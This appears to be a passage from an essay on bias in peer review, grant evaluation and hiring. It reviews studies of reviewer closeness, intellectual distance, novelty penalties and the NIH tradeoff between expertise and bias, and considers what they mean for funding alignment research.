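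Teplitskiy and colleagues looked for the same preference where they had reason to expect little of it. They obtained the reviews of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to PLOS ONE in 2011 and 2012. The journal asks reviewers to judge only whether the science is valid, not whether it is new or important. It has no limit on space and accepts about 70% of submissions, so reviewers gain little by helping a friend or blocking a rival.

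The researchers measured closeness by co-authorship. A reviewer who had written a paper with one of the manuscript's authors was at distance 1, a co-author of a co-author was at distance 2, and everyone else was at distance 3 or more. They scored the reviewers' recommendations from 1 for rejection to 4 for acceptance. They compared first-round reviewers of the same manuscript so that they could rule out that close reviewers had received better papers.

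Reviewers scored papers about 0.11 points higher, or roughly an eighth of a standard deviation, for each step closer they were to the author, after adjusting for the reviewer's prominence. The difference matters more for rejections. The researchers' model predicted that reviewers who had written papers with the author would recommend rejection 7.1% of the time, compared with 20.4% for the most distant reviewers.

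Reviewers might score their co-authors' papers generously because they like them or owe them favours. To separate this from shared scientific views, Teplitskiy and colleagues compared reviewers at distance 2, who shared a co-author with the paper's authors, with reviewers further away. Neither group had worked with the authors, so neither had much reason to do them a favour, but reviewers at distance 2 still scored the same papers about 0.09 points higher. The researchers concluded that schools of thought explain much of the pattern, because scientists who are close in the co-authorship network tend to share views about methods and disputed questions.

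This is a reasonable inference, but they never measured what any reviewer believed. A co-author's co-author may also be a friend from conferences. Authors had nominated more than half of the reviewers at distance 1, and *Author-suggested reviewers rate manuscripts much more favorably* (Acuna, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2022) reports how generous such reviewers are in the same section of the journal. Authors might nominate people out of friendship or because they think alike. The pattern also did not hold up in later rounds of review. Co-authors still gave scores 0.30 points higher than reviewers at distance 2 did, but in the other comparisons the more distant reviewers gave very slightly higher scores. By then, however, reviewers had seen each other's reports.

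Closeness and prominence together explained less than 1% of the variation between reviewers of the same manuscript. The researchers couldn't tell whether close reviewers were too generous or distant ones too harsh. Close reviewers may also understand the work better, a possibility Li examined by studying grants from the US National Institutes of Health. Editors had chosen the reviewers, whereas Boudreau and colleagues assigned reviewers at random in their study of intellectual distance.

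Reviewers at PLOS ONE agreed very little about validity, scoring 0.19 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. An analysis of 48 earlier studies, mostly of journals that also select for importance, found an average of 0.17 on a similar measure, so asking only about validity apparently didn't improve agreement much. This weakens the hope that evaluators with opposed worldviews will at least agree about execution quality, although some of the disagreement may come from carelessness or mood rather than from differences between schools of thought.

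A modest preference can have larger effects when schools differ in size. Prominent scientists train and work with more people, so an editor looking for an expert is more likely to find one from their school. Suppose 80 of the 100 qualified reviewers belong to one school and 20 to another, and an editor picks two at random. The chance of getting at least one reviewer from the other school is 36% for an author from the large school and 96% for an author from the small one. One hostile report may be enough to sink a paper, since Smith, Kennard and colleagues (2025), in *How Values and Uncertainty Shape Scientific Advance in Peer Review*, found that editors tend to side with the most negative reviewer. The small school could then publish less even if both schools were equally biased and did equally good work.

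### When a method has worked before

Reviewers can often give a good reason for preferring their own school's methods, which is that those methods have worked. For example, a neuroscientist who has recorded single neurons for twenty years might prefer a proposal for more recordings to one for simulating a whole network of neurons, and cite discoveries made with earlier recordings. A careful evaluator should consider past success, but some neuroscientists think that studying neurons one at a time misses behaviour that arises only when many of them interact. The reviewer's method may have worked mainly on the questions that the reviewer's school likes to ask.

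Lee and Schunn treat the claim that a piece of research is good as a hypothesis, which people reach by combining what they read with background beliefs, so the proposals alone can't settle it. If everyone on a committee has the same background beliefs, nobody is likely to notice or question them. Teplitskiy and colleagues cite an example from Solomon's work on continental drift. Geologists widely knew the quantitative evidence for drift, but how far they trusted it depended on which part of the world they studied. It was sensible for them to take familiar rocks seriously, as long as they remembered that colleagues elsewhere were looking at different ones.

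Testing whether the neuroscientist's confidence is justified would require counting failures as well as successes. If 10 of 50 funded recording projects had succeeded, and 1 of 5 funded simulation projects, both methods would have a 20% success rate. Recording would have the longer list of discoveries only because it had received more money. A committee that relied on that list would keep funding recording, which would make the list even longer. The successes counted should also be ones that people who prefer simulation would accept, and should involve problems similar to the one in the new proposal.

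An experimenter could also test reviewers directly by giving them two proposals with equally good track records, one from their own school and one from another, and then swapping the details of those records between the two proposals. Reviewers who care about past success should give each method the same credit for the same record. Those who still prefer their own school's method without a relevant difference to justify it show cognitive particularism.

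Where projects have had time to succeed or fail, funders could compare the weakest proposals they accepted from each school. If reviewers held both schools to the same standard, these borderline projects should turn out about equally well. If those from the reviewers' own school do clearly worse, the reviewers probably set a lower bar for it. Comparing all the funded projects would be less informative, because a better method can have better results on average even if reviewers accept too many weak proposals that use it. Both schools would have to agree on what counts as success, which neuroscientists might manage for some questions. Alignment researchers would find it much harder, because they disagree about whether success with today's models counts.

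## How reviewers score distant and novel proposals

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, randomly assigned medical grant proposals to reviewers and found that reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. This is the opposite of what we would expect if reviewers preferred work that resembles their own. Reviewers also seemed to mark down the most novel proposals.

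Intellectual distance is how far a proposal's subject and methods are from an evaluator's expertise, so it varies between evaluators. Novelty is how far a proposal departs from all published research, so it doesn't depend on the evaluator. For example, a routine study of hormone levels is distant from a heart surgeon's expertise but isn't novel, while an untried way of treating diabetes is novel even to a diabetes specialist.

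### A randomised grant competition

The researchers worked with the administrators of an American medical school who were inviting ideas about an endocrine (hormonal) disease. The call named the disease but did not specify an approach. Each applicant worked alone and submitted a hypothesis, usually in about six pages, instead of a full research plan. The 12 best proposals won $2,500 each and formed the basis of a second round with $1 million in grants. First-round evaluators had little to go on except whether an idea seemed worth pursuing, so they were judging something close to research taste.

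The call attracted 150 proposals, and 142 members of the school's faculty agreed to evaluate them. Roughly a third of the evaluators had published on the disease, a third hadn't but had a co-author who had, and a third had no link to it. Applicants and evaluators didn't know each other's names, and evaluators worked separately without knowing who the others were. Administrators randomly divided the proposals into ten blocks of 15 and randomly assigned one block to each evaluator. This produced 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs, or about 14 scores for each proposal. Evaluators scored each proposal's likely impact on patients, care or research from 1 to 10.

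To measure the distance between evaluators and proposals, the researchers had a trained librarian describe each proposal with terms from a standard vocabulary for indexing medical research. They made a similar list for each evaluator by counting the terms attached to the evaluator's papers. They treated the two lists as vectors and calculated the angle between them, which is wide when the lists have little in common. They ranked all the evaluator-proposal pairs from closest to most distant.

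They measured novelty as the share of all possible term pairs in a proposal that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of about 21 million articles. For example, a proposal with 12 terms has 66 pairs, so if six were new, the share would be about 9%.

Evaluators who had never published on the disease scored proposals 0.37 points higher than those who had. On the finer measure, the most distant pairs of evaluator and proposal scored 1.10 points higher than the closest. Specialists might have been harsher markers in general, so the researchers also compared each evaluator's scores for close and distant proposals, allowing for differences between the proposals. The effect was then 0.86 points, with a plausible range of about 0.2 to 1.5. This is half a standard deviation of the scores after removing average differences between evaluators and between proposals.

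An effect of this size could change which proposals win. If the administrators had ranked proposals by the closest evaluator's score instead of the average of all evaluators' scores, the typical proposal would have moved by about 32 places. Some of that movement would come simply from using one score instead of fourteen.

The result for novelty looks larger but is much less secure. Boudreau and colleagues estimated that the most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel ones of similar quality. They could randomise who read a proposal but not how novel it was, so they had to adjust for the applicant's record, the topic, the number of references and other features. They had this information for only 689 evaluator-proposal pairs, or about 50 proposals with 14 evaluators each. Without the adjustments, the difference shrinks to 0.25 points and could easily be chance. They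 reply that the estimate generally became more negative as they added adjustments, which suggests that differences in quality had been hiding a real penalty. Even on their estimate, scores rose with novelty at first, and the penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals.

An earlier version of the study, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (2012), presented the novelty penalty as its main finding. The 2016 version emphasizes distance instead, for which random assignment provides much stronger evidence.

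### Why specialists might score lower

Distant evaluators gave higher scores on average than specialists did, and their scores were no more spread out. Because distant evaluators know less about a proposal, one might have expected their scores to be noisier but the same on average. One might also have expected lower scores from cautious evaluators who didn't fully understand the work.

Boudreau and colleagues found that scores rose steadily with a proposal's distance from the evaluator's own field. If evaluators had favoured their own field to bring it money and attention, close proposals would have scored higher. Evaluators might instead mark down close proposals as competition for their own work, but the researchers expected such rivalry to cause a sharp drop for the very closest proposals, especially the novel ones, and no such drop appeared. They also found no sign that the effect of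 distance depended on the proposal's novelty or on the evaluator's seniority or sex.

They therefore prefer an explanation based on bounded rationality, the idea that people make decisions with limited knowledge and attention. Anyone on a medical faculty can see why a better treatment for a common disease would be valuable, but it may take a specialist to see that the proposed blood test gives unreliable readings in half the patients. If merits are easier to see than faults, extra knowledge will mostly reveal faults, and specialists will give lower scores without any ill will. Bounded rationality could also explain a novelty penalty, because experts may misread a very new idea when they try to understand it through what they already know.

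This explanation fits the results, but the researchers reached it mostly by ruling out alternatives. They didn't record which strengths and faults each evaluator noticed. Rivalry might grow gradually as subjects get closer, which would produce the same steady change in scores. They had no independent measure of quality, so they couldn't tell whether specialists were too harsh or outsiders too generous.

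The experiment contradicts the simple version of homophily, in which any similarity between evaluator and proposal raises the score. It measured only the net effect of closeness, so it doesn't rule out cognitive particularism. Suppose specialists add 0.5 points for work from their own school of thought but deduct 1.5 points for faults that outsiders miss. They would score the work a point lower than outsiders do, despite their bias towards it.

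### When reviewers know who is applying

Hiding the applicants' names removed any chance to favour friends. Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, looked for the same pattern in ordinary reviews, where reviewers could see the names. They analysed 1,450 reviews of 725 biomedical applications, in which reviewers scored each application from 1 to 5 and rated their own expertise in its subject. The most expert reviewers scored applications 0.84 points more harshly than the least expert, so any favouritism towards people in their own field wasn't strong enough to outweigh their harsher scoring.

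This evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomised experiment. Staff had chosen reviewers for their relevant knowledge, and 90% placed themselves in roughly the top quarter of the expertise scale. Reviewers who claim great expertise might also just be confident people who criticise freely. Self-ratings do seem to reflect real closeness, at least in astronomy, where *Enhancing Peer Review in Astronomy* (2024) found that reviewers' ratings of their own expertise correlated with the similarity between their research and the telescope proposals they had read.

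Expertise affected scores less when the reviewer or the applicant was senior. Gallo and colleagues suggest that senior reviewers may know the earlier work of more applicants and so forgive weaknesses in their plans, but the study didn't measure who knew whom.

In Gallo and colleagues' study, pairs of reviewers with more expertise agreed with each other about as often as pairs with less. The study used a hypothetical funding line that 15% of applications would pass. Pairs with more expertise agreed on 33% of the applications above the line and 82% of those below it, compared with 35% and 81% for pairs with less expertise. If specialists score lower because they see real faults, they might be expected to agree more often than other reviewers. Each specialist may have noticed different real faults, but these figures give no reason to think that the harsher scores were more reliable.

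By contrast, Li's analysis of grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the PLOS ONE study both found that closeness to reviewers helps applicants or authors. But they measured closeness through citations and co-authors, which reflect personal ties and schools of thought as well as subject. Two diabetes researchers may publish under the same index terms yet belong to rival camps. Reviewers could therefore judge work in their own subject more harshly while still favoring their own camp within it.

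### What evaluators do with each other's scores

Evaluators often learn what others think before they give a final score. Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues studied this in two medical grant competitions with 369 evaluators and 97 proposals (*Conservatism Gets Funded?*, 2021). Evaluators first scored proposals on their own. Most then saw a range of scores that the researchers had invented but attributed to other reviewers, and could revise their own scores.

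Evaluators who saw scores lower than their own lowered theirs by an average of 0.76 points relative to those who saw similar scores, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45. In the second competition, evaluators also explained their decisions. After seeing lower scores, they wrote more about the proposal and often named weaknesses they had missed or played down. After seeing similar or higher scores, they were more likely to write that they trusted their own judgment.

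The asymmetry may be smaller than these averages suggest. An evaluator who starts with a very high score has more room to lower it than to raise it, and can't be shown anything higher. Among evaluators who started in the middle of the scale and could have seen either higher or lower scores, the simplest comparison gives a drop of 0.63 and a rise of 0.56. But the gap widens again, to 0.91 against 0.51, when Lane and colleagues compare reviews by the same evaluator.

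Lane and colleagues also looked at 160 reviews where the made-up scores matched what other reviewers really thought. Evaluators lowered 40 of these scores and raised 14, and 40% of the winning proposals in each competition would have lost their place. They conclude that sharing scores favours safe projects with few weaknesses over projects with great strengths and obvious flaws, though they did not measure how risky the projects were. Their conclusion is plausible, since *Peer review* (2022), an experiment with mock reviewers' comments, found that a proposal's risks predicted its scores more strongly than its strengths did.

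The researchers told some evaluators that the other scores came from people in their own field, and told the rest that the scores came from another field. This made no detectable difference to how much the evaluators changed their own scores. But the evaluators knew nothing else about these reviewers, and a label such as "microbiome expert" doesn't reveal whether someone shares your views.

### Whether reviewers penalise novelty

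Besides the possible penalty in the endocrine competition, there is similar evidence from elsewhere. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) summarises several studies of grant competitions, including one of a Swiss programme in which scientists with more novel work got lower ratings and fewer awards. It suggests that reviewers may misunderstand novel proposals because these are too far from what they know. But distance alone can't explain the lower ratings, since it raised scores in the randomised experiment.

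Journals seem to treat novelty differently. In *Is novel research worth doing?* (2022), Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues analysed about 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences. They called a manuscript novel if its reference list included pairs of journals that other papers rarely cite together. The acceptance rate was 5.9 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth of manuscripts than for the least novel fifth. The average acceptance rate was 32%.

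Most of this effect came from editors. Reviewers showed little preference either way, except at the physics journals, where they slightly favoured novel work. At *Cell*, a leading biology journal, editors accepted the most novel manuscripts 18 percentage points more often than the least novel ones when reviewers had been equally enthusiastic. Across the 49 journals, manuscripts did best when their references were mostly conventional but included a few unusual pairings. This resembles the endocrine competition, where some novelty helped but a great deal hurt.

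Teplitskiy and colleagues could only include rejected manuscripts that later appeared elsewhere, which left out about half of *Cell*'s rejections. If the missing manuscripts were unusually novel ones that nobody would publish, the true advantage for novel work is smaller or may not exist. They also mostly measured novelty in the published versions, but where they had the submitted version too, the two measures were closely related.

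A more recent study, Azoulay and Greenblatt's *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (2025), separates novelty from risk. It examined which of more than 100,000 NIH-funded grant periods between 1980 and 2015 were renewed. It measured risk by whether the results were extreme, whether they disrupted earlier work, whether the scientist had changed direction, and whether the topic stood out from what others in the field were studying. Depending on the measure, renewal rates for the riskiest tenth were 4 to 11 percentage points below those for the safest tenth, whereas more novel research was renewed more often than less novel research.

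Novelty and risk often do not go together. When scientists set out to make insulin with recombinant DNA in the late 1970s, nobody had done it before, but earlier work had established the basic techniques, so Azoulay and Greenblatt consider the scientific risk limited. Ignaz Semmelweis's nineteenth-century case for handwashing involved little technical risk, but it put his career at risk because it contradicted established medical opinion. An evaluator who turned down a similar proposal today might be reacting more to disagreement than to novelty.

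Some of the penalty for risk may be justified, because a committee deciding on a renewal can see whether the first grant produced anything. Azoulay and Greenblatt argue that the penalty is probably too large. Among renewed grants, patents cited papers from the riskier ones more often.

### Why the studies disagree

Timing could explain much of the conflict. Evaluators in the endocrine competition judged untested ideas, while journal editors and committees that renew grants see results. Teplitskiy and colleagues describe a model by Gross and Bergstrom in which unbiased evaluators mark down novel ideas as proposals but favour them as papers. Suppose a reviewer thinks one hypothesis has a 90% chance of being true and another a 10% chance. As a proposal, the second looks like a probable failure. If both experiments then give convincing positive results, the second will change the reviewer's mind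 much more, and the reviewer may well prefer to publish it.

Manuscripts that reach a journal have also been through a selection that proposals haven't. Scientists abandon between a third and a half of the projects that funders reject, and they drop others when the experiments fail, so the novel manuscripts that editors see may be better, on average, than the novel proposals that grant reviewers see. Grant studies can instead overstate reviewers' bias against novelty. If early novel ideas are often worse than conventional ones and researchers can't fully adjust for this, a reasonable preference for better proposals will look like a penalty for novelty.

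The measures of novelty also differ. A proposal to try a common diabetes drug on a rare eye disease might combine index terms that have never appeared together while citing only journals that doctors routinely cite together. It would count as novel in the endocrine competition and conventional in the journal study. Reviewers also use the word "novel" in more than one sense. According to *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025), reviewers gave papers with older references lower ratings for empirical novelty, but the age of the references made almost no difference to ratings for technical novelty. *A review on the novelty measurements of academic papers* (2025) adds that reviewers with different research experience perceive novelty differently.

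Reviewers disagreed no more about novel work than about conventional work in either the endocrine competition or the journal study. This weakens the criticism that averaging reviewers' scores hurts novel work, which would be a serious problem if such work divided reviewers into admirers and critics. *Choose Your Moments* (2023), a study of how biomedical researchers choose between proposals, starts from the idea that novel work seldom gets consistently high ratings, so it loses when agencies fund the proposals with the best average scores.

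### Distance in subject and disagreement in worldview

People who fund or hire alignment researchers usually judge ideas before there are results, so the findings on grants are more relevant to them than those on journals. But they can't apply the grant findings directly, because Boudreau and colleagues measured what evaluators worked on, not what they believed.

Two interpretability researchers may read the same proposal for finding signs of deception inside a model. Both know the methods and would notice the same technical faults. One thinks such tools will eventually let developers catch a deceptive system, and the other has concluded that they will never be reliable enough. The two are equally close to the proposal in subject, but only one accepts its premise. Researchers also commonly share a viewpoint but not an area of expertise. A theorist and an engineer who designs safeguards for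 untrustworthy models may both think alignment is extremely hard, yet neither may be able to check the other's work.

The two effects could offset each other. Suppose a funder's evaluators, all experimentalists, read a mathematical proposal about the nature of goals. They may score it too high because they miss an error that a theorist would have caught. They may also score it lower because they doubt that such mathematics will ever help. If the effects are about the same size, theory and experiment will get similar average scores, and the funder could wrongly conclude that the evaluators have judged both well. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that proposals have an advantage when no reviewer has direct expertise in them. In alignment, proposals from agendas with few senior researchers are the most likely to lack an expert reviewer, and the evaluators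 who score them instead may also be the least sympathetic to them.

It is therefore hard to infer opposition to an agenda from a specialist's low score, or support for it from an outsider's high score. Discussion among reviewers could make the scores even harder to interpret. If alignment evaluators behave like the medical ones, one colleague who rejects an agenda's premise could lead the others to look for faults in a proposal they had liked. Their revised scores would then look like independent technical criticism.

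To isolate viewpoint bias, an experimenter would have to compare reviewers who work on the same subject but hold different beliefs. For example, interpretability researchers with opposite views about how hard alignment is could score the same interpretability proposals. Boudreau and colleagues could have made a similar comparison if they had also asked their evaluators which theories of the disease they accepted.

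## Expertise and bias in close reviewers

A reviewer can score harshly or generously on average and still be good at telling strong projects from weak ones. Someone who works on the same subject as an applicant usually understands the application better than an outsider, but may also want it to succeed because it would bring money and attention to their field. A funder that excludes close reviewers to avoid this bias also loses their expertise.

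In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Danielle Li (2017) studied both effects at the NIH. She concluded that reviewers were better informed but also more biased about projects in their own area, and that the benefits of expertise weakly outweighed the harms of bias.

### A model of the tradeoff

Suppose that a reviewer's score for a project has three parts:

score = true quality + noise + bonus for closeness

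Noise is random error, which decreases with expertise. The bonus is the reviewer's bias towards projects in their own area, and is zero for other projects.

In this example, the true quality of two projects differs by one point on a ten-point scale. A neutral reviewer, who is close to neither project, makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 points on each. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, this reviewer ranks the better project first 64% of the time. A close reviewer, who works in the same area as one of the projects, makes errors with a standard deviation of only 0.5 points on that project but still 2 points on the other. The table gives the close reviewer's chance of ranking the two projects correctly. The average assumes that each project is equally likely to be the better one.

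| Bonus for closeness | Chance of a correct ranking if the close project is better | Chance if the distant project is better | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| 0.5 points | 77% | 60% | 68% |
| 1 point | 83% | 50% | 67% |
| 2 points | 93% | 31% | 62% |

On average, the close reviewer does better than the neutral one until the bonus reaches about 1.65 points, which is more than the real difference between the projects. But the bonus hurts applicants from other areas. With a bonus of 1 point, a better project from outside the reviewer's area wins only 50% of the time, compared with 64% under the neutral reviewer. A bias against close projects does as much harm as favouritism of the same size, but it hurts applicants from the reviewer's own area instead.

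The bonus matters only when the reviewer compares projects from different areas. If both projects are close to the reviewer's own work, the bonus cancels out whatever its size, and the reviewer ranks them correctly 92% of the time. Close reviewers also have an advantage only if expertise makes their errors smaller. If their errors are as large as everyone else's, any bonus makes their rankings worse than a neutral reviewer's.

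Li's model adds a committee that knows whether the reviewer is close to a project and decides whether to follow the reviewer's advice. If the bias is small, the committee follows the advice and accepts that a few undeserving projects will get through. If the bias is too large, the committee ignores the advice and loses the reviewer's information.

Close applicants can also succeed more often without any bias. Suppose a committee funds projects it expects to be worth at least 7 out of 10, and the typical application is worth 5. Vague praise from an outsider might raise the committee's estimate to 6, while detailed praise from a specialist raises it to 8. Only the specialist's praise gets the project funded, even if both reviewers are honest. To find bias, Li therefore had to know how good the applications were.

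### How Li measured closeness

*Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), an early draft of the study, describes the method in detail, though some of its estimates differ from the published ones. The data cover 93,558 R01 applications from 36,785 scientists between 1992 and 2005. The R01 grant averages $1.7 million over three to five years and is the main source of funding for most academic biomedical laboratories in the US. For each application, Li knew the final score, the funding decision and who attended the committee meeting. The NIH destroys individual reviewers' scores after each meeting, so she could study only the decisions of whole committees.

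She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Applicants can't easily manipulate this measure, though they could if it were based on whom they cited. It also captures a kind of closeness that the NIH's conflict-of-interest rules allow. Those rules bar co-authors, advisers and colleagues from discussing or voting on an application, but not reviewers who find the applicant's work useful.

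Better scientists get more citations, so a simple comparison would confuse closeness with ability. Li got around this by using the distinction between permanent and temporary committee members. An average meeting had 17 permanent members, who serve four-year terms, and 13 temporary members, whom administrators call in as needed. Permanent members have more influence because they typically give the initial assessment of eight to ten applications, compared with one or two for temporary members, and have to attend every discussion. But the two groups have similar scientific records, and 40% of the temporary members at a given meeting later served as permanent members.

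Suppose two applicants to the same committee have similar records, and two committee members have cited each applicant's work. The members who cited the first applicant are permanent, and those who cited the second are temporary. If applicants like the first tend to do better, the likely reason is that the members who knew their work had more say in the decision.

This comparison could still mislead, because an administrator might bring in a temporary specialist only when the permanent members don't know an applicant's work. Applicants close to a permanent member would then tend to be more famous. Li checked for this and found that, among applicants with the same number of close reviewers, those close to permanent members and those close to temporary members had nearly identical records. She also compared the same applicant's results at meetings with different numbers of close reviewers,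 and again found bias in the applicant's favour.

Without these precautions, comparing well-connected applicants with the rest would have overstated the effect of close permanent members almost fivefold. Before any adjustment, each additional close permanent member was associated with a 3.3 percentage point higher chance of funding, when the average chance was 21.4%. Adjusting for the applicant's record reduced this to 1.5 points, and holding the total number of close reviewers fixed reduced it to 0.7.

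### How Li measured quality

Funders can see how the projects they supported turned out, but usually not how the rejected ones would have. R01 applicants, however, have to present such advanced preliminary results that they often publish the work even if the NIH rejects them. Li searched for papers by each applicant that were on the subject named in the application's title and published within a year of the review, then counted their citations through 2008. For example, she matched a 2001 application about traumatic brain injury and marrow stromal cells to a paper on treating brain-injured rats with those cells.

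This method would make the committees look like better judges than they were if winning a grant led to more citations. A year is hardly long enough for new money to produce papers, and Li also tested for this effect. Each NIH institute has its own budget, so one application may be funded while another with the same score from the same meeting is not. Among applications with equal scores, the funded ones did not have systematically more citations.

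The measure is still crude. In the published analysis, at least three-quarters of both the funded and the unfunded applications had no citations by this count, partly because the rules for matching papers to applications were strict. Citations also come from the reviewers' own scientific community. If that community overrates established scientists, reviewers who favour them will appear to have good judgment. Li acknowledges that this could hide bias, although comparing applicants with equal numbers of close reviewers should reduce the problem.

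### What Li found

In the draft, each additional close permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by about 0.5 percentage points regardless of the application's quality, which Li attributes to bias. An applicant would have needed about 73 more citations to gain as much through quality. Including the effect of better information, the total advantage was 3.1% of the average chance of funding. Teplitskiy and colleagues give the published figure as 2.2%.

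Committees were also better at judging the quality of close applicants. An extra 100 citations raised an applicant's chance of funding by 1.09 points if the applicant's only close reviewer was permanent, compared with 0.67 points if that reviewer was temporary. In the published analysis, committees were roughly twice as responsive to quality when the close reviewer was permanent.

Expertise and bias have opposite effects on a weak applicant's chances, because a close reviewer may favour the work but will also see its faults. In the published analysis, another close permanent member made no detectable difference to the weakest quarter of applications, but raised the chances of the strongest quarter by roughly one to two percentage points in most versions.

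What looks like bias may be reviewers recognising good work in their own area that other scientists fail to cite. Li replies that citations would then predict funding less well for close applicants, but they predicted it better. This is good reason to doubt that undervalued work explains the whole effect, though it could explain part of it.

To weigh reviewers' expertise against their bias, Li estimated which applications would have won if committees had treated applicants close to permanent members like everyone else. About 2,500 decisions would have changed. Fewer close applicants would have won grants, but the funded projects would have produced 2–3% fewer citations. *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (American Economic Association, 2017) puts the loss in average quality from excluding close reviewers at around 3%. The net benefit of including them is therefore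 small, and the simulation only reorders the applications. A real ban would bring in new reviewers, who might know more or less than the simulation implies.

The calculation also leaves out people whom bias discourages from applying, because it compares only the applications that were submitted. The American Economic Association reports Li's concern that students from minorities or rural institutions might see a field as an old boys' club and never enter it. In Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased* (2013), she also says that scientists who expect bias against their field may put less effort into their research.

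Committees differed far more than closeness could explain. At the median committee, a one-standard-deviation increase in quality raised an application's chance of funding by 6.3%, compared with 4.7% without the influence of closeness. But in the bottom quarter to third of committees, better applications were less likely to win. The NIH might therefore gain more by finding out what is wrong with its worst committees than by changing its rules on close reviewers.

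The balance between expertise and bias may be less favourable for finished papers. Teplitskiy and colleagues argue that a manuscript should contain everything a reviewer needs to judge it, so close reviewers should have less of an information advantage. They still found that close reviewers gave higher scores. Editors, however, may be different. Teplitskiy and colleagues cite Laband and Piette's study of economics journals, which found that articles by authors with an institutional tie to the editor received about four more citations on average than other articles. This suggests that editors used their connections to find good papers.

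### Why close applicants gained in one study and lost in another

Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned proposals to evaluators and found that evaluators gave lower scores to the proposals closest to their own expertise. This conflicts with Li partly because the two studies define closeness differently. Boudreau and colleagues measured overlap in subject, whereas Li identified reviewers who had cited the applicant, which usually means they found the work relevant and often means they built on it. Li's reviewers also covered a narrower range of subjects, since each NIH committee specialises in a theme such as cellular signalling, while the evaluators in the experiment came from across a medical school.

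The studies also measured different outcomes. Boudreau and colleagues had each evaluator's own score, but Li saw only how a committee's evaluation changed when close reviewers had more influence over it. A close reviewer might have found more faults than anyone else on the committee and still persuaded the others that the project was important.

The experiment hid applicants' names, but NIH reviewers could see them, so respect for an applicant's earlier work could soften their criticism. Boudreau and colleagues say that visible names and committee discussion make it hard to attribute Li's result to intellectual distance. But visible names can't fully explain the difference between the two results, because Gallo and colleagues found that expert reviewers scored more harshly even when they could see who was applying.

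Reviewers had more to gain at the NIH than in the experiment, where the prizes were much smaller. An R01 can sustain a laboratory for years and strengthen the field around it. In a guide for applicants that Li quotes, a reviewer imagines favouring their own speciality: "if you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're not doing interesting science". Li found that closeness affected funding decisions more than scores, and suggested that reviewers act on their bias more when it could decide the outcome. If so, evaluators in a competition with small prizes would have less reason to favour their own area.

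The stage of the work may matter too, because a specialist can probably find more gaps in a six-page hypothesis than in an R01 application that describes nearly finished research. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown. But the two findings are compatible, because specialists can be strict about their subject and also loyal to particular people or approaches within it.

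### Whether the tradeoff holds in alignment

Li could estimate whether expertise outweighed bias because biomedical research has a rough measure of quality that covers rejected work and becomes available within a few years. Alignment research has no agreed measure like this. So a funder can't assume that close reviewers do more good than harm in alignment just because they did at the NIH.

Expertise probably makes judgments of execution quality less noisy. An interpretability researcher can tell whether the graduate in the opening example has a sound plan for finding an AI model's hidden goal. But the researcher has had no feedback on whether success with today's AI models will help with far more capable ones. On that question, an evaluator who shares the applicant's worldview may add a bonus to the applicant's score without judging any more accurately, which always makes the ranking worse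 in the model.

Citations would be a poor substitute for the missing measure. Suppose 500 people work on one agenda and 25 on another, and both groups mostly cite their own colleagues. A funder that favoured the larger agenda would probably see its grantees collect more citations, and could take this as proof that its reviewers had judged well, even if the smaller agenda were more useful. Li's measure has the same weakness, but it is more serious in alignment, where people disagree about whether whole agendas can help.

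Rejected applicants would also be harder to follow. Many people who apply for fellowships don't have a nearly finished project, and some will leave the field if they don't get a place. Even with an agreed measure, a funder might have too few applications to learn much. With 1,000 applications instead of 93,558, the uncertainty in an estimate like Li's would be about ten times as large, too large to detect a bias of half a percentage point.

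An NIH committee can also discount the advice of a member who obviously works in the applicant's area. A mentor who chooses their own fellows may have nobody to discount their judgment. An evaluator who knows the subject but rejects the applicant's worldview would still have the expertise, but might replace the close reviewer's bonus with an equally harmful penalty. The case for relying on close reviewers is strongest when funders rank proposals within a single agenda, because every proposal then gets a similar bonus, and much weaker when they divide money between agendas.

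## Cultural fit in hiring decisions

Unlike grant reviewers, who may never meet the people they fund, employers have to work with the people they hire. This gives them another reason to favour people like themselves. In *Hiring as Cultural Matching*, Rivera (2012) studied how elite law firms, investment banks and management consultancies hire professional staff. She found that evaluators wanted competent people who also shared their hobbies, experiences and style of self-presentation. They often cared more about this similarity than about how productive a candidate would be.

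### How shared hobbies became evidence of merit

Between 2006 and 2008, Rivera interviewed 120 people involved in hiring, 40 from each industry. She asked what qualities they wanted and what they had thought of recent candidates, and she asked résumé screeners to judge some invented résumés. She also spent nine months as an unpaid intern in one firm's recruiting department, where she questioned evaluators after interviews and sat in on the meetings where they chose candidates. She had set out to study gender, but noticed how often evaluators judged candidates by similarity to themselves.

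The firms recruited mainly at prestigious universities, for jobs that paid two to four times what graduates of the same universities earned elsewhere. The interviewers were working professionals with little training in interviewing, and they might later share an office with the candidate.

When Rivera asked evaluators to rank their criteria for interviews, 72 of the 120 put fit first. By fit they mostly meant what someone was like outside work, and they counted skill with clients separately. Fit came first for 30 of the 40 evaluators at law firms, 26 at banks and 16 at consultancies. Differences in the interviews explain this order better than teamwork does, since new consultants do the most teamwork and new lawyers the least. Law firms relied on informal conversation, banks added a few basic questions about finance, and consultancies gave candidates 20 to 30 minutes on a business problem.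 Evaluators with less evidence of ability relied more on fit, although the three industries differ in other ways too.

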